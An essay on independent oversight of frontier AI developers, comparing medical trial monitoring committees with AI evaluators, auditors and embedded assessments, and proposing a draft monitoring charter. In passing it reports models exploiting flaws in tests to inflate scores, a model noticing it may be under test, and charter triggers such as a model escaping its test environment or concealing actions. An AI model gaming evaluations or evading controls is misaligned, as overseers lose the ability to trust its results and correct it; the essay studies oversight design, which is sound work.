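A pass is also much weaker evidence of safety to someone who knows about earlier failures. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and that a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20%. Someone who knows only that a model passed should think it 82% likely to be safe. Someone who knows that it first failed four times, and that nothing important changed between tests, should put the chance at about 0.1%. If the engineers fixed the problem after the fourth failure, the pass is good evidence again. So whoever judges the final result needs the earlier results and an honest account of what changed.

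Treating any single failure as decisive would also be a mistake, because a safe model with a 10% chance of failing each of five independent tests has a 41% chance of failing at least one.

### Two boards that had to speak up

People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, many doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress the extra beats, which they reasonably expected to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to confirm this. It compared three drugs with a placebo, mainly in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. Its designers were so confident that they originally planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit.

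In April 1989 the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because patients taking them were dying at a higher rate than patients taking the placebo. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs had improved the proxy measure but more than doubled the death rate.

No individual doctor could easily have noticed the harm, since heart patients often die anyway. Detecting it took someone who had the combined results and was less invested in the theory. The board's other decision shows that a committee's recommendation to continue doesn't certify safety. The board let the third drug, moricizine, continue because the evidence at that point didn't show harm. In a follow-up trial, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660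 who weren't taking it.

The second case was about what a company told the public. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The trial's monitoring board promptly wrote to the company and to US health officials, worried that the announcement relied on outdated figures. The board had seen later data, which reportedly put the vaccine's effectiveness between 69% and 74%. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the board's concern public within a day. AstraZeneca replied, much as Merck had over VIGOR, that it had used a prespecified cut-off date. On 25 March it published an updated figure of 76%.

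Outsiders could not have known that the gap was only three percentage points until the company published the newer figure, which it did quickly because of the board. The board could object because it had already seen the data, and it could complain to a government institute that was willing to publish the complaint. Because the gap was small, one could still reasonably argue that the public row did more harm to confidence in a good vaccine than the error did.

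### Who comes closest to this today?

Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team that looks for flaws in the company's own safety arguments. In 2025 the team published a review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. The review broadly accepted the report's conclusion but criticised parts of its argument. The team knows a great deal and can examine evidence that outsiders never see. But a medical committee's conflict-of-interest rules would exclude everyone on the team, because they are employees, usually own shares in the company, and advise the executives who decide whether to release a model.

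OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than a medical data monitoring committee. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (2024) that it could delay model launches over safety concerns. But it is less independent, because it is a committee of directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, by campaigners who are very critical of the company, finds that nine of the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, also sit on the company's own board. One of the other two is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who has chaired the safety committee.

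The directors do have an unusual legal duty to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The duty comes from agreements with two state attorneys general, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that follows OpenAI's restructuring. It would stop a director from openly trading safety for revenue, but it is much less useful against motivated reasoning, because a biased director can sincerely believe she is serving the mission.

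Companies can also abolish internal bodies. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that this was the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart. OpenAI may have had good reasons for each change, but a medical sponsor that disbanded its committee would have to follow a procedure written before the trial.

Government institutes are more independent but often become involved later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the US and UK institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the version it planned to launch. This gave the assessors some view of how the model was developing, but they had no standing right to see every result, and under such voluntary arrangements they could only advise.

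| Body | What it sees | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical monitoring committee | All results, by treatment group | Throughout the trial | Advise the sponsor to change or stop the trial |
| Anthropic's stress-testing team | Internal evidence and draft arguments | As the company prepares a risk report | Criticise the argument, sometimes publicly |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | What the company and outside assessors report to it | As decisions reach the board | Delay a launch |
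| OpenAI's outside assessors | Selected models, tests and records | During fixed pilots | Publish findings, after redactions |
| Government institutes | Some early and near-final versions | Mostly before release | Advise the developer |

### OpenAI's plan for outside assessors

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for such access. Three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in their own letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised ongoing, employee-like access on 12 September. They urged the company to keep its word.

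Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that the company should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups of assessors: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them.

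Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff have six weeks, from early December, to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning and many old transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

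That last provision is the best part of the design. The assessors are more independent than the directors, and the directors can delay a launch, so together they come closer to a medical monitoring committee than either does. But Transluce is reviewing a set of tests for six weeks, while a monitoring committee stays until the trial is over. Transluce also writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and it plans to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

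Apollo Research has a larger pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls and whether models do so when OpenAI's own staff use them. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

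By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing over how much Apollo would see. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to say whether the models would act against their users or whether the safeguards would catch them, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

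NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers had already said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad the programme exists because nobody forced OpenAI to create it and the groups are credible. Both judgements seem right. The dispute with Apollo also shows why the FDA wants a charter before the first analysis. The two organisations both wanted the pilot, but they signed an agreement and then disagreed about what it covered.

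### A draft charter for one model

A committee that looks only at the finished model would find some dangers too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, and that it then wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and restored limited access.

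The charter below therefore starts before training and ends at release. Its numbers are invented.

1. **Members.** The company's board appoints seven people before training starts: two computer-security specialists, a biosecurity specialist, two researchers who study how models misbehave, a statistician, and someone who has served on a medical monitoring committee. The company can remove a member only for breaking confidentiality or acquiring a conflict, and must publish the removal.
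2. **Conflicts.** Members hold no shares in the company or its competitors and do no other paid work for them. Nobody serves who has publicly argued for or against releasing this model. Members declare any other strong views about AI risk, and the board appoints people who disagree with one another.
3. **Evidence.** An independent test team keeps a set of secret tests and reports the scores only to the committee. The company hands over all its own results, including those from tests it abandoned.
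4. **Grading.** Blinded graders judge the transcripts. Committee members, who know which model is which, don't regrade them.
5. **During training.** The committee reviews three checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model. If one crosses an early-warning score, the company tightens security and the test team repeats the test on fresh tasks within a week. Training continues in the meantime unless the model could do harm from where it is running.
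6. **Before internal use.** Staff don't give the model access to the company's code or networks until the committee has made a recommendation. A small group then uses it for two weeks, with complete logs, before anyone else does.
7. **During internal use.** The company reports certain events within 24 hours, such as a model leaving its test environment, using a password nobody gave it, or concealing what it has done. One such event is enough for the committee to recommend a pause.
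8. **Before release.** The committee considers the whole record. A version passes only if it succeeds on two separate sets of fresh tasks, and after any failure the company must explain what it changed.
9. **Advice.** The committee can recommend that the company continue, continue with changes, pause, or not release the model. If the evidence is too weak to judge, it recommends a pause. The chief executive can reject the advice, but only in writing, with reasons, to the directors responsible for safety. The company takes no further step until they have the letter.
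10. **Publication.** On release, the committee publishes its recommendations, whether the company followed them, and what it was unable to examine. If the company misstates the results, the committee can correct it publicly without permission. It leaves out details that would help an attacker.

The rule about two passes comes from the earlier arithmetic. If an unsafe model passes one test 20% of the time, it passes two independent tests 4% of the time. Over five equally unsafe versions, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 67% to about 18%. But a safe model that passes each test 90% of the time fails at least one of the two 19% of the time and has to wait for another round.

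The third clause is a compromise. In medicine the sponsor doesn't see how the groups compare, but engineers can't train a model without seeing how it performs, so the secret tests keep only some of the results from them. If one of these tests reveals an immediate danger, the committee should tell the company at once, even though this spoils the test.

The drafters would also have to decide whether the committee may weigh a model's benefits. Medical committees do, because a cancer drug with serious side effects may still be worth taking, but the FDA advises against showing groups that only screen for side effects whether the drug works. An AI committee probably needs to know about benefits that bear on safety, such as a model's usefulness in repairing software flaws before attackers find them, but it does not need sales forecasts.

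A well-designed committee can still have no effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. The written refusal in the ninth clause is a fairly weak safeguard against this, though it is about as much as most medical committees can expect from the sponsor itself.

### Could it work inside an AI company?

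Drug trials can last for years, while AI developers may release models a few months or even weeks apart. The FDA raises a similar concern about short trials, where every patient may have had the drug before a committee can meet. It suggests planned pauses before each dose increase, or an independent monitor who can act quickly. The charter applies the first idea through a review before each increase in the model's access, and a company could apply the second by keeping one committee member on call.

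The developer could also keep the same committee for several models, so that members don't have to learn everything again each time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly reviewed whole companies, and METR aimed to repeat the review periodically, whether or not a release was coming.

A pause is also feasible. Besides the one in July, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A few days at each stage is a small delay by comparison. Still, a company in a close race will mind each day, which could put pressure on a committee that wants to be reappointed.

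Secrecy is a fair concern, since a leak could help thieves, rivals or hackers. Medical committees also keep valuable secrets, because someone could profit on the stock market from an early look at a trial's results. OpenAI's pilots use company devices in company offices, which suggests that the risk of leaks is manageable. Deciding what the public gets to learn is harder. Under its terms, Transluce can't write about internal-only models, which are also the ones that nobody outside the company can test.

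Members would be hard to find. The FDA accepts that too rigid a definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable people, and the problem is worse in AI, where many experts work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. If the company also excluded everyone with strong views about AI risk, it would lose many of the people on both sides who have thought hardest about the subject. The charter therefore excludes only those who have already taken a position on this particular model, and otherwise relies on a mixture of views.

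The committee needs somewhat less expertise because it reads results instead of producing them. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review its method for training models to have dangerous abilities, because few other organisations had the equipment to repeat the experiments. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The process took weeks and changed the final method. But reviewers who don't run the experiments depend on the company to give them a complete record, so the committee also needs the charter's independent test team, and skilled testers are scarce too.

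The lack of a comparison group is the most serious objection. In CAST, 63 deaths meant something because there were only 26 in the placebo group, and nobody can give a new AI model to half the world and withhold it from the other half. Makers of medical devices have a related complaint. Their trade association told the FDA that its draft seemed to overlook trials that have no control group or use past patients as one, as RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported. (The draft does mention such trials, but only briefly.)

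Some events don't need a comparison. If a patient on a new drug develops Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, doctors can often blame the drug based on that one case. They can't do the same for a heart attack in an elderly patient, who might have had one anyway. Similarly, the committee can act on a single report of a model breaking out of its test environment, but it needs a comparison to judge a report of insecure code, because people and older models write that too.

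For these more common faults, a company could create its own comparison group during internal use by randomly choosing half of its engineering teams to get the new model first while the others keep the old one. Blinded reviewers could then count the serious faults in each group's work. This would take little extra work, since companies often introduce new tools gradually. It wouldn't show what criminals will do with the model, or how it will behave after a year of use by millions of people. The committee could keep meeting for a few months after release and compare reports of misuse with those for the previous model, but a rare catastrophe may not be preceded by smaller events that the committee could count.

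## Does an outside reviewer remove the bias or bring another?

An outside reviewer has no launch to protect, but someone still chooses her, usually pays her, and decides what she can see. Researchers in other fields have measured how much these arrangements affect what reviewers report.

### Drug trials, accountants and factory chimneys

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to conclude in its favour (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies concluded in the product's favour, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

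The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. A company can also run a careful trial against too low a dose of a rival drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and a quality check of the published papers could easily miss both. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

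Nobody assigned the researchers to their sponsors at random, so the review can't separate these explanations. In the experiments described in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman controlled who worked for whom. Volunteers valued a fictional company, some as its buyer or seller and others as an auditor working for one side. The auditors also gave a private estimate, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. These private estimates still favoured the client, so the auditors weren't merely flattering their clients. In a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article on this research, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wrote that the sellers' auditors valued the company about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did.

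The same article describes a test in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for someone else, even though they had no real client to lose. In practice, auditors have reputations to protect and can be sued, which may restrain them, but they also have fees at stake and often know the client well. An outside AI evaluator who thinks of the developer as a client could easily come to share its view of an ambiguous result.

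The best evidence on what to do about this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must hire an auditor to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. These factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other engineers repeat a sample of the measurements (back-checks). In the second year, they also paid auditors more for being accurate.

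Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within a limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

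The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. The old system was also plainly corrupt. Auditors often charged less than proper measurements would have cost, which suggests that some never took them. An honest expert who gives a model the benefit of the doubt has a very different motive from a corrupt auditor, although random assignment and central payment should weaken both motives. Back-checks are harder to copy, because an engineer can measure a chimney again, but nobody has an instrument that shows whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

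### The terms of METR's reviews

METR began its review, which included the criticisms of the Opus 4.6 staff survey described earlier, on 6 March 2026, about a month after Anthropic released the model. This was too late to affect the release, though the review could still affect what people believed about it. Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document on the evidence and answered questions in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two finished versions on 27 April.

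METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could say if there were redactions. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. It did neither, although the review was unflattering. METR wants future companies to have the right to redact but not to veto.

A veto can distort what the public learns even if companies seldom use it. Suppose reviewers find serious faults in half of all safety reports, and companies block half of those critical reviews. Then only a third of the published reviews will be critical, even though none was edited. Anthropic's terms included a good partial remedy by letting METR say publicly throughout that it was doing a review, so people could have asked why if the review had never appeared.

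A company that sees a draft review can correct its report before the criticism is published, which improves the report but makes the criticism look unfounded. Writing two versions of the review was a sensible answer to this smaller problem. METR recommends reading the original version, which doesn't take the expected corrections into account.

Apollo Research, another tester of Opus 4.6, had much less time. According to the model's system card, it first got an early version in late January, less than two weeks before the release. The model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo thought this would keep it from learning much about the model's alignment without a lot more work, and it gave no formal assessment. Declining was useful, because an evaluator keen to please could have truthfully reported that its early tests had found nothing terrible.

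METR has since negotiated different terms, though they haven't improved in every respect.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | A non-public document and answers to questions | Redact text or veto the review |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, on four companies | The companies' best internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Redact information about itself, or withdraw silently before approving any for release |
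| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redact text, but METR could disclose this |

For the most recent of these, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they still didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast.

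Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, which is a good safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. People tend to interpret such evidence according to their hopes and fears, and the public has to take METR's interpretation on trust.

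The same access let METR catch a difference between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

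"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, and an outsider with only the public report couldn't have known which was closer to the actual figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

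### What can staff tell an evaluator?

An evaluator who doesn't know a company well needs its staff to tell her which questions to ask. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made giving that help look risky. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

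OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't disclose the specific reasons, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI also didn't link the firings to METR.

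Korbak did make that link. Korbak reported that OpenAI had said, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang's stated reason was different. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and IT staff hadn't removed it when Wang asked. Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes, according to the three researchers' letter. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and understood that the work had senior support. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

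Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more sensitive information or treating former staff unfairly. The three have an interest in presenting themselves well, and their separate explanations don't all concern evaluators. But Korbak and colleagues raise a problem that exists whoever is right. They write that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that nobody left at the company knows what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month can get someone fired the next. Staff who are unsure will probably say less to evaluators, even if every dismissal was deserved.

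The letter asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November include such rules, but they are tight. NPR reported that when an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

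A company has a legitimate reason to control these conversations, because an engineer trying to be helpful could give away a trade secret or a security weakness. But a list of approved employees lets the company choose whom the assessors hear from. Even if it honestly picked the people who know most about a subject, it could leave out the junior engineer who thinks the tests are broken. A better rule would let assessors draw some names at random from the staff directory. The nondisclosure agreement would still bind the assessors, and the company could promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering their questions truthfully.

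### Critics with orders to find fault

Another approach is to accept that reviewers will lean one way and make use of that. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They want each safety case to face challengers, both inside and outside the company, whose explicit task is to find flaws in it. It makes sense to give someone this task because a developer's staff set out to show that the system is safe.

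Their arithmetic suggests that challengers would find plenty to question. They took a small piece of a safety case about hacking. The piece had seven parts, all of which had to hold. Assuming the parts were independent, someone would need to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Someone who was 95% confident in each part should be only about 70% confident in the conclusion. A challenger who casts serious doubt on just one part therefore weakens the conclusion a lot.

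But this may also make the challenger's job too easy. Almost any long argument looks weak if every step has to hold and a motivated critic can slightly lower the confidence in each one. A developer can fairly reply that some steps support each other, or that several separate arguments lead to the same conclusion. Barrett and colleagues accept that other structures might do better.

Barrett then led a team that tried the method on a real case. In 2025, Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. They had little contact with DeepMind,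 which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft of their paper near the end.

The reviewers spent much of this time filling gaps in the safety case. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had written it purely as research. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so they chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion and incidents killing between 100 and 1,000 people. They also had to work out how the company might use the model. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

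These gaps also give a reviewer the freedom a developer has when choosing a threshold late. A reviewer who has to decide what counts as severe can make the same safety case look strong or weak. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues explained their choice, but it would be better for the developer to define the harm before the review starts.

Outside reviewers did notice things that DeepMind's staff may have been too close to the work to see. The safety case rested on the assumption that human employees under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need extraordinary stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers. Someone with access to an important system had made a mistake that the usual checks missed, even though nobody had hidden anything.

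The reviewers' most useful advice is that each reviewer should list the ways a system could cause harm before reading the developer's list or hearing the other reviewers' views. Otherwise people tend to check the dangers already listed and forget to ask what is missing. They also recommend judging which parts of the case are weakest before asking the developer. They found that a formal method of weighing the evidence made them think harder, but its outputs weren't directly useful.

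It is harder to say whether they judged the case fairly. They openly approached it "with the mindset of trying to show" that the system wasn't safe, and they held it to the standard for a release decision, although it may have been only research. No second team with neutral instructions reviewed it for comparison. Barrett had also recommended outside challengers the year before, so could be expected to find them valuable. The team still praised DeepMind for publishing its argument, and wrote that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

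A good test would give challengers several safety cases, some sound and some with planted errors, and count both the errors they found and the sound steps they attacked. Determined critics find problems, but until someone runs this test, we won't know how many of those problems matter. Still, everyone knows which way an appointed critic leans and can allow for it, which is harder with a supposedly neutral reviewer. The people deciding on a release should hear the developer's reply before they accept the critic's objections.

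### Who should choose, pay and publish?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for reviewing AI companies. It calls for independent auditors to check companies' safety claims using non-public information, and to examine whole companies instead of single models. Its many coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might well do such audits. These staff have a stake in the plan, but they also know better than most people what is wrong with the present arrangements.

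Developers currently tend to invite the evaluators they want, so they don't need to pressure anyone. They can pick a group that tends to be lenient and not invite a harsh one back. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the protocols for its embedded assessments, but it still chose the assessors. Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would go further than these measures.

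Payment is easier to see than an evaluator's dependence on access, but it is probably not a larger problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it did use free tokens (model use that is normally paid for) from the company, mostly to analyse data. An evaluator that refuses a fee still needs the company's permission to do another assessment.

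METR has been unusually frank about relying on good relationships with AI companies, and about how this affected both the design of its *Frontier Risk Report* exercise and smaller decisions along the way. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR was slow to object to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each of these decisions is reasonable by itself, but they all make the companies look better. METR stands by its conclusions.

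If a central pool that every developer funded and none controlled paid the auditors, their fees would no longer give them a reason to please a particular company. But a company could still refuse to readmit an auditor it disliked unless the pool's operator could require companies to admit the auditors it sent.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The paper recommends that the leading developers soon reach the second level, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. After a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game them. Motivated reasoning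 is easier to address than deception, because an honest company will hand over evidence that undermines its own conclusion if asked.

The sensible compromise is to let a company correct factual errors and redact real secrets before publication, but not block a report or soften its conclusions. The reviewer should always be able to disclose how much the company removed and whether her conclusions depended on the removed material. Brundage and colleagues would also send the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. After METR's autumn assessment, a second group of experts could usefully have read the redacted evidence and reported whether they agreed with METR's interpretation.

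Auditors in Gujarat knew that someone might repeat their measurements. AI evaluators could expect a similar back-check if another group reran a random sample of their tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar on a larger scale, an "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the US board that oversees the firms auditing public companies.

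OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) focuses on a different part of the problem, which is what evaluators should report. They should state exactly what claim the test supports, which version of the model they used, how much time and computing power it had, and how they looked for errors. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, they should describe the score as a lower bound. In one hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising.

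This is good advice, and much of it would also improve developers' own reports. But the playbook doesn't cover who chooses the evaluator, who pays her or whether she can publish. OpenAI also supplies guidance on getting the most out of its models, and asks anyone evaluating their capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding software. OpenAI knows its models best, and evaluators can use other methods as well. They should do so, because anything the company overlooks about its own model is likely to be missing from its testing instructions too.

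The playbook also contains some evidence on whether outside evaluators are biased towards finding danger. METR measures a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People who read the transcripts then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator who only wanted an alarming number would have kept the first estimate. METR also agreed with Anthropic, in both the spring and the autumn, that the risk of catastrophe was low.

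This doesn't show that evaluators in general are unbiased. People who worry about AI are more likely to take a job testing it for danger, and people who don't may be more willing to work for a developer. A non-profit that finds nothing alarming for several years may struggle to interest its donors. Checking a model's successes for cheating can only lower its score, so an evaluator should check the model's failures as carefully, in case a task was impossible or the model refused to try. The playbook recommends that evaluators look for both kinds of error.

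Random assignment wouldn't remove a bias that most evaluators share. If every qualified group worries about AI, a company will get a worried evaluator from any of them. The people running a pool of evaluators could include specialists from fields such as computer security and medical statistics who haven't taken part in the debate over AI risk, and pair them with evaluators who know the models well. They could also ask both to write down their conclusions separately before comparing them.

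All of this needs more evaluators than there are now. OpenAI's first phase has four organisations, and METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. With so few groups, the same companies and reviewers will keep working together. Brundage and colleagues rightly treat growing the profession as urgent, but warn that quality must not suffer, since having many lenient auditors would give companies more of them to choose from.

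## What makes medicine follow these rules, and what could make AI developers do so?

Drug companies fix their endpoints in advance and hand over their data mostly because they can't sell a new drug otherwise. Since 1962, American law has required a company to show that a drug works before selling it, and the FDA can refuse approval if the trials are unconvincing. Most of the other rules would be much weaker without that power.

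### A regulator that can say no

The FDA gets involved before a trial begins. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the agency its plan, and the agency has 30 days to block the trial. For an important trial, the company can also ask the FDA to agree in writing to the endpoint and the analysis. The agreement makes it hard for the company to change the endpoint later, or for the FDA to demand a tougher one after a good result.

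After the trial, the company submits data on individual patients, and the FDA's own statisticians can rerun the analysis. A journal's reviewers usually see only a manuscript, so they are much less likely to catch an omission like the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper.

Ethics boards and journals also put pressure on researchers. A board has to approve a trial before the first patient enrols. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance, which matters a lot to researchers whose careers depend on publishing. But journals are much worse at checking whether a paper matches its registration, as *COMPare* found.

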